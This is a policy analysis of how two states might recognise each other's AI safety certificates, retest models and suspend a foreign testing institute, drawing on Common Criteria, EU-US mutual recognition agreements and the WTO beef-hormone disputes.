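A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the weights will almost certainly change the hash, but nobody can rebuild the weights from it, so B can hold the hash without holding the model. The hash shows only whether two files are identical, so B can't use it to judge whether a change made the model more dangerous. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before a user's first message. A small edit to it can change the model's behavior without changing the hash of the weights, so the prompts, tools and safeguard files need hashes too. The institutes also need to record inference settings, such as how much randomness the model uses and how long it may reason.

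Developers have good reasons to refuse to hand over weights. A copy in a foreign institute gives thieves a second target, and anyone who steals it can remove the safeguards. The simplest compromise is for the developer to keep the certified version on its own servers while both institutes hold its hashes. Storage would cost little, but the developer must keep the old software working and find chips for the retest. It may also worry that a plaintiff will use the preserved version in court.

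If the retest runs on the developer's servers, B would need a power like the European Commission's to make the developer switch off logging.

A may also refuse. Its transcripts could contain working instructions for a weapon, and its questions could reveal what its weapons experts know. Either could also prove that its institute made a mistake. The Canadian institute gives contamination as another reason to withhold sensitive test data. Contamination happens when test material ends up in a model's training data. If A's questions leaked in April and the developer accidentally trained on them, the current version would do better under A's protocol without having become more capable in general. B could then mistake contamination for a change in the model. A's institute should hold back some questions of similar difficulty from every test so that it has clean ones for a retest.

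If nobody kept the certified version, B can't fill in the first two columns of the table. It can still recognize new elicitation, because the current version would score 9 under A's protocol, close to what A reported, and 34 under B's. But if the model had changed, it would score 27 under A's protocol and 30 under B's, and if A's institute had tested it poorly, it would score 21 and 25. Both scores under A's protocol are far above the one on the certificate, so B can't tell whether the developer or A's institute is responsible.

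A and B could deal with this by requiring the developer, in their agreement, to keep the version for the life of the certificate and a few months afterwards. If the developer then couldn't produce it, the two states would presume that the model had changed. That would give a developer a reason to keep a version that might clear it, and stop a careless developer from shifting the blame to A's institute. The presumption shouldn't apply if A's institute lost the records. The problem is smaller for a downloadable model, because the original weights are probably still on thousands of computers and the hash can identify a true copy.

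### Which version a certificate covers

Software security has had rules on changed versions for years. The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, and governments that join their recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the arrangement's development board (CCDB), applies a certificate to the version the laboratory evaluated and provides three ways to deal with what happens later.

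If the developer changes the product, it writes a report on how the change affects security. The certification authority decides whether the effect is minor or major. After a minor change, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's public listing, a process called maintenance. After a major change, an independent laboratory must re-evaluate the product, although it can reuse results that still apply. The authority then issues a new certificate.

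The third route, re-assessment, is for a product that hasn't changed but faces new methods of attack. The laboratory updates its analysis of weaknesses and may try new attacks. If the product fails and its sponsor keeps the report private, the authority treats the certificate as no longer valid. If the sponsor publishes the report, the certificate keeps its original validity and the authority publishes the lower level of resistance the product reached.

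The 2021 edition is no longer the latest. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's certification body, CSEC, relies on a February 2024 edition but still lists maintenance and re-evaluation as the two ways to extend a certificate to an updated product.

These routes fit the crossed retest well. The new version needs re-evaluation if the version effect is large, and the old version needs re-assessment if the protocol effect is large. CCDB also warns that maintenance gives no assurance against attack methods discovered after the first certificate, so a series of approved minor updates would give B no assurance against a jailbreak discovered in July.

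The size of an update is a poor guide to its importance. CCDB notes that a change to a very small part of a product can greatly affect security, while a widespread change may have no effect on it. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. Japan's certification agency, IPA, tells developers who have used maintenance several times to check the total change since the first certified version, as well as the latest change. A model that gains two points on a weapons test with each of ten updates would pass a check of each one but end up 20 points higher.

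The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model much more broadly. They treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main training on a huge body of data, and count everything the provider later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. Both Mythos Preview checkpoints would count as one model if they came from the same pre-training run. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, so it can't escape its duties by calling an update minor.

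Under a different European Commission rule, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold and that the guidelines aren't legally binding.

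Suppose a company fine-tunes somebody else's model four times, each time using a tenth of the original training compute. The total is 40 percent, which is more than a third, although no single modification exceeds a third. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether to add such modifications together.

The EU rules determine which company has to manage a model's risks, but they would work badly for certificates. If A's certificate covered a model in the EU's broad sense, it would apply the results of a March test to every later checkpoint. The one-third threshold wouldn't protect B either, because removing refusals takes little compute and adding a browser needs no training. A and B should start from the Common Criteria rule, so that a certificate covers only the version whose hashes appear on it.

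Developers could reasonably complain that they update models too often to wait for a full evaluation each time. A's institute could instead approve small updates after a short test under the March protocol, and compare every update with the version it first certified. That comparison would need more than ten runs, since ten would usually be too few to detect even a rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 percent.

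### What a retest cannot decide

A retest can't show whether A's testers should have known better. The scores of 8, 31, 9 and 34 show that the March version would have failed under B's protocol, and that A's institute probably carried out its own protocol correctly. But the scores would be the same whether a researcher invented B's method in July or A's institute ignored it after every other institute had adopted it in January. B has to settle that with dated evidence on questions such as when the method appeared, whether A's staff had access to it, and what the agreement required them to try.

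The scores may point to poor testing, but only the transcripts and records of A's institute can show whether it made an honest error or changed the results on purpose.

The retest can also repeat an error in B's work. If B's protocol lets the model find the answers online, both versions will score higher under it, and the higher scores will look like the effect of new elicitation. Someone has to read the transcripts of both the old and new runs, and B's institute may not be the right body to do that when its own method is in question.

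The number of successes in 100 runs doesn't measure uplift directly, because uplift also depends on what else an attacker could use. If the change in model version did affect the results, that doesn't put the developer at fault unless it had a duty to report the change.

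## Suspending recognition of the foreign assessment body

State B has restricted the model and refused the certificate of 1 March, but it must still accept whatever A's institute certifies next. Suspending recognition would end that duty, but it would also hurt developers whose models nobody has questioned. B therefore first needs to know how much it can infer about the institute from one mistake.

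### Inferring a bad institute from one miss

Suppose 1,000 institutes each test one dangerous model. In this invented example, 10 percent of the institutes are deficient and miss 40 percent of dangerous models, while the sound ones miss 5 percent. The 100 deficient institutes miss 40 models and the 900 sound ones miss 45. So 40 of the 85 institutes that missed a model, or 47 percent, are deficient.

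One miss has raised the probability that A's institute is deficient from 10 to 47 percent. That is a good reason to investigate the institute, but not quite enough to suspend recognition if B has to show that a failing is more likely than not. The figure was only 14 percent when the institute had relied on a trial so small that even a competent team would usually have missed the effect, because a miss is much weaker evidence of deficiency when the danger was hard to find.

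The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. One miss raises the probability to 14 percent if 2 percent of institutes are deficient, and to 77 percent if 30 percent are. B should settle on a starting figure before any dispute, for example from past audit results, so that its officials can't pick whichever number gets the institute suspended.

Learning the cause of the miss can change the estimate even more than the miss itself did. Suppose that 4 in every 100 dangerous models get past any institute, sound or deficient, because someone finds a new technique or the developer changes the model. The institute's own errors let through another 1 in every 100 at a sound institute and another 36 at a deficient one. The 85 misses then divide up like this.

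| Cause of the miss | Deficient institutes | Sound institutes | Chance that the institute is deficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| New technique or changed model | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| The institute's own error | 36 | 9 | 80% |

If the retest points to a new technique or a changed model, the probability that the institute is unsound returns to its original 10 percent, and B has no case against the institute. If the retest points to the institute's own error, the probability is 80 percent, which is enough for suspension but probably falls short of the clear proof that withdrawal should require. Nine of the 45 institutes that made their own error are sound, and an institute that found and reported its mistake is more likely to be one of the nine.

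B should also count the institute's successes. If A's institute had caught three other dangerous models, the 47 percent would fall to 18 percent. Another independent miss would instead raise it from 47 to 88 percent, but two misses by the same inattentive grader shouldn't count as independent.

B must also disclose how many of A's certificates it checked. A sound institute that has tested twenty dangerous models has a 64 percent chance of having missed at least one. If B keeps retesting A's models until it finds a mistake, it will probably find one even if the institute is sound.

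### Twenty days to a suspension

Suppose A's test records reach B on 1 September. A's institute had promised to ask its questions about toxins with the model's safeguards off. B finds in the logs that the institute left them on and marked the refusals as wrong answers, so B now has evidence that the institute itself made an error. Suppose also that A and B copied their suspension rules from the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States*, the 1998 treaty from which they took the rule for B's emergency restriction.

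Under Article 8, B must notify A in writing that it contests the institute's "technical competence or compliance" and intends to suspend recognition of the institute. B must give an objective and reasoned justification, and pointing to the uplift it found in August isn't enough. The broken promise about safeguards is a failure of compliance. If the institute had kept its promises but employed graders who couldn't recognize a correct answer about toxins, B would have to contest its competence instead.

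A must promptly tell its institute, which may rebut the charge or correct the fault. The two governments then discuss the dispute in a joint sectoral committee, where regulators from both sides deal with one type of product. If that committee hasn't resolved the dispute within ten days of B's notice, it goes to the joint committee that runs the whole agreement. If the joint committee reaches no decision in another ten days, B can request the suspension and A can't stop it.

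If B sends its notice on 10 September, the case reaches the joint committee on 20 September and the suspension can begin on 30 September, the day before B's emergency order on the model lapses. If A and B had no sectoral committee for AI, the case would go straight to the joint committee and B could suspend recognition in about ten days.

The joint committee gives each side one vote and decides only by unanimous consent. B can therefore block any decision in A's favour and wait for the deadline, and nobody outside the two governments examines its reasons. Article 8 also sets no minimum time for the institute's reply. It gives no hearing to developers who are waiting for certificates, although they would lose the most business.

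A has one possible way to delay B. Either committee can call for verification of the institute's competence, which the government in whose territory the institute is located normally carries out. The only deadline is that it should do so "in a timely manner". A could propose a verification on the nineteenth day and then argue that the committee has reached a decision, so the automatic suspension no longer applies. But the proposal also needs B's vote, and B should agree only if the verification has an end date or the suspension starts in the meantime.

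A could also suspend its own institute. Article 6 requires each side to give its designating authorities, the agencies that nominate assessment bodies, the power to suspend those bodies, and Article 10 requires the agencies to audit them regularly. If A suspended its institute on 2 September and began correcting the test, B might never need to send a notice. This works best for private laboratories, because AI institutes are mostly part of government and A's designating authority might have to discipline another department or its own.

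### Why withdrawal is harder

Withdrawal under Article 9 starts with a written proposal from B. The institute gets at least thirty days to refute B's case or correct the fault, and A has sixty days to state whether it agrees. The institute leaves the list only if A confirms the proposal. If A instead defends the institute's competence, the two sides may then carry out a joint verification, after which B can propose withdrawal again and A can oppose it again.

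A deadlock therefore favours the state that doubts the institute when the dispute is over suspension, but the state that defends it when the dispute is over withdrawal. This difference is justified because B may need protection while the two governments argue, and they can reverse a suspension if the institute turns out to be sound. Withdrawal is harder to reverse, since the institute needs a new nomination from A and confirmation from B before it can return to the list.

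However, the protection against withdrawal is weaker than it looks. Under Article 8(g), a suspension stays in effect until both sides agree on the institute's future, so B could withhold its agreement and leave the institute listed but suspended for years. B wouldn't accept any of the institute's new certificates during that time, and developers would lose as much as they would from withdrawal, without B having to convince A of anything.

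### What Article 16 is for

Article 16 of the agreement, "Suspension of recognition obligations", lets a government suspend its obligations under a sector annex, but not because of a bad assessment. One ground is that the government's own products have lost access to the other side's market, either because the other side broke the agreement or because it introduced new testing requirements and wouldn't recognize the bodies designated to meet them. The only other ground is that the other side no longer maintains authorities with the legal power to carry out the agreement.

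When A's institute misses uplift in a model, B's developers can still sell their own models in A, so B has lost no market access. A's authorities also still exist and have the same powers. B could argue that a state which never audits its institute has no capable authority, but it would need evidence of general neglect beyond one faulty test.

Article 16 is more useful to A. If B suspended A's institute without objective reasons, A's developers would lose access to B's market because B had broken the agreement, and A could stop recognizing B's institute in return. A could do the same if B suddenly required a new elicitation protocol and refused to recognize A's institute as competent to run it. So B has a practical reason to write its suspension notice carefully, even though no court will review it.

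### Leaving the agreement

Article 21 also lets either side end the whole agreement, or one sector annex, with six months' written notice and without giving reasons. During those six months, B must still accept new certificates from A's institute unless it has also suspended recognition of the institute, so termination alone is too slow a response to a bad test result.

Ending one annex can have wider effects than B intends. The two governments must try to agree on amendments that preserve the other annexes, and if they fail, the whole agreement ends at the same six-month mark. The 1998 agreement covers telecoms equipment and recreational boats, among other things. If it had included an annex on AI, a dispute over a toxin test could have ended recognition for recreational boats as well.

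*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for treaties that would cap the computing power used to train models. That is at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so six months' notice is not unusually long. Finke based the four months on how quickly a state outside the treaty could build a large data centre, since members would need that much time to respond.

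A and B could similarly ask how long B would need to replace A's tests. B's institute might take over the hacking exercises in a few weeks, but the organizers of the 2025 laboratory trial in biology needed more than a year to set it up. Six months' notice could leave B with no new biological evidence of that quality, so B might want a longer notice period for biology than for cyberattacks.

An agreement with no exit clause would be worse for both sides. Finke quotes Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state normally can't leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 makes a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. States that have written rules for suspending an institute would struggle to use that exception when an institute fails, because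 the rules show that they foresaw the possibility.

An exit clause that requires a special reason can cause disputes. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw over extraordinary events, and Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. Article 21 avoids such disputes because either side can leave without giving a reason.

### Medicines, aircraft and accreditation

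The medicines annex to the same agreement gives each side more freedom. Under Article 13 of the EU-US Joint Committee's 2017 version, either side may suspend recognition of an inspection authority without the other's agreement. The suspending side must act objectively, give reasons, and notify both the other side and the authority in writing. If the other side asks, it must then discuss its reasons and the corrections it wants. The ten-day period does not apply, because Article 3 of the annex excludes Articles 6 to 11 of the main agreement.

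This fits the way recognition begins. In the main agreement, a new body joins the list only after one side proposes it and the other confirms it. In the medicines annex, each side assesses the other's authorities and decides alone whether to recognize them. According to *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency assessed each EU country's regulator separately. It can therefore suspend one country's inspectors and keep relying on those of the others. B would want the same option if A were a union of states with several AI institutes.

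Medicines are also the closer comparison because their inspectors are public authorities, like most AI institutes. But the public record of how well the rules work is short. The FDA says the original 1998 annex was "never fully implemented", and regulators have relied on each other's inspections under the new version only since late 2017.

The FDA's guide suggests that suspension should be rare. If American and European inspectors reach different verdicts on the same factory, the agency expects them to discuss why, since each inspection is a "snapshot in time". That description fits A's test in March and B's in August fairly well, although the two AI institutes may be able to rerun an old test, which factory inspectors usually can't do.

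The EU can also respond if it thinks the FDA has judged one of its regulators unfairly. If the sectoral committee can't settle a disagreement over an FDA assessment, the EU can declare a formal disagreement, and the whole annex ends three months later unless the committee agrees on another date. Ending the annex over one disputed assessment would be drastic, so the prospect probably deters the EU from using the rule as much as it deters the FDA from being careless.

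Aviation allows a much narrower suspension. Under Article 18 of the *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, an aviation safety treaty signed in 2008, each side must enter consultations within 45 days of the other's request. If consultations fail, either side may stop accepting the findings "over which there is disagreement". The suspension takes effect 30 days after a written notice with reasons.

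An AI agreement should allow similarly narrow suspensions. If A's institute mishandled its toxin questions, B could stop accepting its findings on biological and chemical weapons but keep accepting those on cyberattacks. Developers who only need a cyber certificate would be unaffected. But B would have to check that the fault is limited to the biological and chemical tests. An institute that scored refusals as wrong answers on toxin questions may have done the same in its hacking exercises.

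The Common Criteria arrangement for software security limits the damage in advance by recognizing only some certificates. It covers those up to EAL 2, the second-lowest of seven levels, and those based on security requirements that the members wrote together, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. A and B could similarly begin by recognizing only tests that are easy to repeat, such as hacking exercises, and leave out biological trials until each state has seen how the other's institute works.

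Accreditation bodies, which check laboratories' competence, recognize one another as a group after peer evaluation. Their two international networks merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated on 1 January 2026. Bodies from about 90 economies had joined one of the older networks, so an accreditor in B that doubted its counterpart in A would have to persuade other members and couldn't simply wait for a deadline. Deciding as a group makes it harder for one state to punish a commercial rival, but may take longer. The group's decision also wouldn't change B's treaty obligations to A.

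| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 agreement, suspension | Reasoned doubt about a body's competence or compliance | 20 days if the sides disagree | No duty to accept the body's new results | Both sides agree |
| 1998 agreement, withdrawal | Written proposal | 60 days for a reply | Body leaves the list, but only if the other side agrees | New nomination that the other side confirms |
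| Medicines annex, suspension | Objective reasons in writing | None | No duty to accept the authority's new documents | Both sides agree, or the suspending side approves the authority after a reassessment |
| Aviation agreement, suspension | Failed consultations over certain findings | 30 days after notice | No duty to accept new findings of the disputed kind | Exchange of letters |
| 1998 agreement, termination | No reason needed | Six months | The annex or the whole agreement ends | New agreement |

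B has already restricted the one model it has evidence against, so it seldom needs to suspend an institute overnight and need not demand the medicines rule, even though that rule is the fastest. Twenty days gives the institute time to point out that B has misread a log, and the wait does B little harm if it can retest anything the institute certifies in the meantime. In cases of fraud, where the records show that somebody in A's institute invented results, B should be able to stop accepting the institute's certificates the same day.

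### Certificates issued before the suspension

A suspension under Article 8 applies only to work the institute does afterwards. B must keep accepting earlier results unless its regulator decides otherwise on health, safety or environmental grounds, or because the product fails another requirement covered by the annex. The same rule applies after withdrawal and termination. The medicines annex allows exceptions only for health or safety. Findings made before an aviation suspension also stay valid, although each side keeps a separate power to take immediate safety measures.

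Governments replaced the May 2000 version of the Common Criteria arrangement with a new one on 8 September 2014. BSI reports that certificates issued under the older version before that date are still recognized under the older rules.

Keeping earlier certificates valid is fair to developers, who relied on them when they signed contracts and hired staff. But if A's institute made the same mistake in every test since January, every certificate from that period is doubtful.

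The degree of doubt depends on what share of the models the institute tests are dangerous. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 are dangerous and that the institute never fails a safe one. A deficient institute that misses 40 percent of the dangerous models will certify 940 models, of which 40, or 4.3 percent, will be dangerous. For a sound institute, about 0.6 percent of certified models will be dangerous. If B has admitted ten models certified by a deficient institute, there is a 35 percent chance that at least one is dangerous.

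In the earlier example, B needed a probability of 20 percent to justify a sixty-day restriction. A risk of 4 percent per model is well below that, so B shouldn't restrict all ten. But a 35 percent chance that it has admitted at least one dangerous model is too high to ignore. B should keep the certificates in force and retest the models, starting with the most capable. For many of them, rescoring A's saved transcripts may be enough, and would quickly show how many of the "wrong answers" were refusals.

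The 1998 rule also leaves a gap during the twenty-day procedure. A's institute knows from 10 September that it may lose recognition on 30 September, and B must accept anything it certifies before then. Developers would have good reason to rush to get certified in that period, and B should not have to rely on hurried tests by an institute already under suspicion. If A's institute certified an unrelated model on 5 September, before the notice, that certificate should have the normal protection. Certificates issued after the notice should be provisional until B has had time to check them.

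The protection for earlier certificates may not help AI developers for long. If a certificate covers only one version of a model, the developer needs a new assessment for each update, and B would no longer accept one from the suspended institute. A certified phone can stay on sale unchanged for years, but an AI developer that updates its model every month would soon have to choose between selling an outdated version in B and finding another recognized institute.

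### Getting recognition back

Article 8 doesn't specify what the institute must do to regain recognition. It only requires the two governments to agree on the institute's future, so B must consent. An aviation suspension also ends by agreement, though an exchange of letters can lift it immediately. Neither rule sets a deadline, so a suspension could outlast the problem that caused it. The government in B might find it convenient to keep a foreign competitor's institute suspended, or its officials might not want to be blamed if something went wrong after they lifted the suspension.

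The medicines annex provides a clearer way to end a suspension. The suspending side must discuss the necessary corrections if the other side asks. It can then reassess the authority, and a positive result ends the suspension without a joint decision. The reassessment must relate to the reasons for the suspension, so the suspending side can't answer each correction with a new, unrelated complaint.

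The text is less clear on whether the suspending side must reassess the authority. Article 5 obliges each side to assess authorities on request "as expeditiously as possible", and the annex counts a reassessment as an assessment. But under an appendix, a side only "may" reassess an authority it has suspended. Lawyers in A would therefore cite the article to argue that reassessment is required, while lawyers in B would cite the appendix to argue that it is optional. An AI agreement should make reassessment an obligation.

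Finke argues that a good condition for relaxing an AI treaty is accurate, easy to verify and backed by successful precedent, and leaves governments enough control over their own decisions. These aims can conflict. B wants to know whether the institute is competent again, but the two sides could argue about that indefinitely. A ninety-day waiting period is easy to verify but doesn't show that anyone fixed anything. Finke also warns that people with money at stake will try to satisfy the condition whether or not that serves its purpose.

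A blind test would come closer to satisfying both aims. B, or both institutes together, could prepare ten models that they know are dangerous, for example by removing the refusals from existing models and confirming what the altered versions can do. They would mix these with harmless models and give them all to A's testers without saying which are dangerous. A's institute would pass if it caught at least nine of the ten. With the earlier figures, a sound institute would pass 91 percent of the time and a deficient one less than 5 percent of the time.

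A pass would lower the probability that the institute is deficient from 80 to 17 percent, even if B gave it no credit for any correction it had made. A stricter standard of ten out of ten would reject a sound institute 40 percent of the time. The models should be different each time, or the institute could learn to recognize the test without getting better at its job. Building ten such models is expensive and creates a security risk, so for a narrow fault B could instead use old transcripts with known errors. In A's case, a tester who can pick out the refusals in fifty transcripts has shown that this fault is fixed.

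A time limit is still useful as a backstop. If a suspension lapses after six months unless B produces new evidence, B can't prolong it by doing nothing. A could then refuse to hand over its records and wait for the suspension to end, but the agreement can deal with this by pausing the six-month period while A's institute withholds records or refuses a test.

### What an AI clause would need

A and B could write a clause that combines the twenty-day period, the narrow scope of the aviation rule and the reassessment used for medicines. In plain words, it might read as follows.

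1. A state may suspend an institute's findings in one field, such as biological weapons, if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the institute lacked the necessary competence or failed to do what it had promised. A missed danger is not enough by itself.
2. The written notice must identify the fault, the retest results and the number of the institute's certificates that the state checked. It must also list the corrections that would end the suspension.
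3. The institute has fourteen days to reply. The suspension starts on the twentieth day unless both states agree otherwise, or at once if there is evidence that the institute falsified results.
4. Certificates from before the notice remain valid. Certificates issued after the notice are provisional for thirty days so that the relying state can retest the models. A state may refuse any single certificate on grounds of health, safety, cybersecurity or national security, with reasons.
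5. When the institute reports that it has made the corrections, the two states must reassess it together within seventy days, and only on those points. If it passes the agreed test, recognition resumes without a vote.
6. The suspension lapses after six months unless the state that imposed it gives new evidence. The clock stops while the institute withholds records or refuses a test.
7. Withdrawal requires clear proof of a serious failing, and either both states' consent or a ruling under the agreement's dispute procedure.
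8. Either state may end the AI annex with six months' notice, or twelve for biological findings. The other annexes stay in force.

The seventy days come from the medicines annex, which gives the FDA that long to assess a European authority after receiving a complete translated file. The annex requires audits only every five to six years. In that time, an AI institute could go from testing chatbots to testing systems that run a whole cyberattack, so A and B should audit their institutes every year.

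B's government may object most to the fifth point, because B would have to recognize the institute again even if B's ministers still distrusted it. But B would help design and run the test, and it could still restrict any model that gave uplift. If B still distrusted the institute after it passed a fair test, B's doubts would probably be about A's government, and B should consider leaving the annex rather than keeping the institute suspended.

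## Who decides a disputed suspension

On 30 September, State B suspends recognition of A's institute because the institute tested a model with its safeguards on and counted the refusals as wrong answers. Suppose A replies that the institute repeated the toxin questions with safeguards off, and that B overlooked those runs in the logs. One government is wrong about a plain fact, but under the 1998 rules that A and B copied, nobody outside the two governments has the power to find out which one.

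### What the joint committee can do

The joint committee can take up any question about the agreement that the regulators in a sectoral committee have failed to resolve. A can show B's delegates the second set of runs, and they may change their minds, but A can't outvote them because the committee decides unanimously. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* has no arbitration clause. Under Article 2, if talks about lost market access fail, the side that lost access has 90 days to invoke its right to terminate the agreement. A could leave the agreement, or stop recognizing B's institute in return, but neither step would reverse a wrongful suspension.

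The medicines annex that the EU-US Joint Committee adopted in 2017 describes its sectoral committee as a "forum to discuss" disagreements over recognition and suspension, so B could keep a suspension in place even if the discussion ended without agreement.

Governments settle many disputes by talking. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* (March 2026) reports that over two years members resolved eight disputes themselves, while five ended with a panel report that nobody appealed. A committee works well when one side can quietly correct an honest mistake, but badly once a minister has publicly announced the suspension.

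### Seven possible deciders

A and B could give the decision to somebody else. The times in this table are rough estimates, except those for the joint committee and the WTO.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | Same day | That of B's institute | None | B's own, and whatever A hands over |
| Joint committee | 20 days, then deadlock | Regulators and diplomats | None | What each side chooses to show |
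| Joint technical panel | Two months | High | Depends on the chair | Good if members already have clearance |
| Third state's institute | One to three months | High | Weak if it works closely with A or B | Needs the trust of both |
| Arbitration | Six months to two years | Legal, with hired experts | High | Limited |
| WTO panel | 15 and 37 months in two disputes over hormones | Trade law, with outside scientists | High | Limited |
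| Standing international body | Months, once it exists | Could be high | High, if large members don't control it | Needs powers that states have yet to grant |

B has to be able to act first, so the choice is about who can correct it afterwards.

A joint technical panel usually has one member from each side and a neutral chair. If a neutral expert reads the logs correctly 80 percent of the time, three who judge independently and decide by majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time. But if A's member always sides with A and B's with B, the chair decides alone, and the panel is right only 80 percent of the time. A and B would do better to agree on a list of experts before any dispute and draw all three members from it by lot, excluding their own nationals.

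A third state's institute already has staff and computers, so it could start sooner. But the institutes in this field work closely together, and the third state may have developers who would profit if A's lost access to B. Arbitrators have fewer such ties and can issue a binding award, but they are usually lawyers who would need experts to explain the logs. Arbitration suits a dispute over withdrawal, where the institute's future is at stake and nobody needs an answer within weeks.

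### Reviewing the institute or the reasoning

A reviewer could ask whether A's institute was deficient, or only whether B had sound reasons for thinking so. In the earlier example, the institute's own error raised the probability that it was deficient to 80 percent, assuming that 10 percent of all institutes are. If only 2 percent are, the same error gives 42 percent, which is too low for suspension. A reviewer who has to decide which government is right must choose between those starting figures, while one who looks only at B's reasoning can ask whether 10 percent was defensible and whether B settled on it before the dispute.

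The WTO has dealt with the same choice in its disputes over beef. The European Community banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. That agreement requires a government to base such measures on a risk assessment. The WTO Appellate Body's *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) held that a panel should decide whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support the assessment, not whether the assessment is correct.

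A panel following that ruling first identifies the science on which the government relied. It then checks that this science comes from a qualified and respected source and meets the standards of its field, even if most scientists disagree with it. Finally, it decides whether the government's reasoning from the evidence is objective and coherent, and whether the results are strong enough to justify the measure. The panel in the hormone case instead surveyed six scientists and largely followed the majority or the opinion it found best argued, and the WTO Appellate Body reversed its findings on the ban.

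Under the ruling, a government may also adopt a provisional measure if the science is too thin for a full risk assessment and the measure rests on the relevant information available. It must then look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence before a government could call settled science insufficient. On appeal, the judges accepted that one qualified and respected view can be enough if it casts doubt on the link between the evidence and the conclusions about risk.

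That agreement doesn't cover AI models, but A and B could borrow its legal tests. B's emergency restriction of 2 August fits them well, because B's institute is a qualified source, the restriction is temporary, and B has to keep testing. If two other institutes repeated the institute's test and found no uplift, B could still keep its restriction for a while, as long as its own method was respectable.

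The suspension deserves less deference. Deference makes sense when a government is choosing how much risk its own people should bear, because they suffer if it is too relaxed. B's claim about A's institute is about what somebody else did in March, and B has no special right to be reasonably mistaken about whether the second set of runs exists. A reviewer should therefore decide that fact for itself and defer to B only on matters of judgment, such as how serious the omission was. Withdrawal should get a full review because it is hard to reverse.

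One side also has to bear the burden of proof, and so lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a disagreement among researchers over who that should be. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. Both positions could be right at different stages of this case. B should have to prove the fault it alleges. Once B has done so, A's institute should have to show that it has corrected the fault.

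### What the hormone disputes cost in time

The WTO set up the first hormone panel for the United States on 20 May 1996, according to *EC – Hormones*. The panel reported on 18 August 1997, and the Appellate Body on 16 January 1998. The European Community lost because its ban on hormone-treated meat was not rationally related to its own risk assessments. It did not comply by the deadline of 13 May 1999. In July 1999, arbitrators valued the harm to American exports at 116.8 million dollars a year, and the United States imposed 100 percent duties on European goods worth that amount, according to the US Trade Representative's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. Canada also retaliated, at a level of 11.3 million Canadian dollars, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*.

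In 2003 the Community revised the ban, making it permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others, and claimed that it now complied. The Americans kept their duties, so the Community brought its own complaint on 8 November 2004. USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* records that the panel began in February 2005 and should have finished in six months, but postponed its report three times, once because it couldn't find a date for a hearing with the experts. It reported on 31 March 2008.

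The appeal report followed on 16 October 2008. The Appellate Body found that the panel had used the wrong standard, but it couldn't complete the analysis itself, so it made no finding on whether the revised ban was lawful and told the parties to start another proceeding. Both sides welcomed the report. A European spokesman quoted in The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* called it "an important decision", and the American side praised it in Drovers' *WTO vindicates sanctions in the EU-hormone dispute*.

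Europe and the United States reached a deal in May 2009, thirteen years after the first panel began. Europe gave more duty-free access to beef raised without the hormones, and the United States reduced its list of penalized goods. Neither side had to admit it was wrong about the science, and they were still arguing about it in January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017). A ruling can set the penalty for refusing to comply, but a government that cares enough will accept the penalty rather than comply.

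The choice of experts also damaged the second case. Two of the panel's scientists, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had held leading posts on the international committee whose hormone assessments the Community was disputing. The panel thought this experience made them more useful. The Appellate Body accepted that they were highly qualified, but found that people who had helped to write the committee's assessments would naturally judge the Community's against them. It concluded that the panel had denied the Community a fair process.

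A and B could easily repeat that mistake. If the third state's institute had helped A design its March protocol, the institute's staff shouldn't judge B's criticism of that protocol. Perhaps a few dozen people specialize in testing models on toxins, so this rule may exclude many of the best. Those excluded could still appear as witnesses.

### The security exception

If A took the dispute to the WTO, B might answer that the matter concerns national security. Article XXI(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main WTO treaty on goods, allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to traffic in arms and military supplies, or be taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations" (text reproduced in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions*,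 2025).

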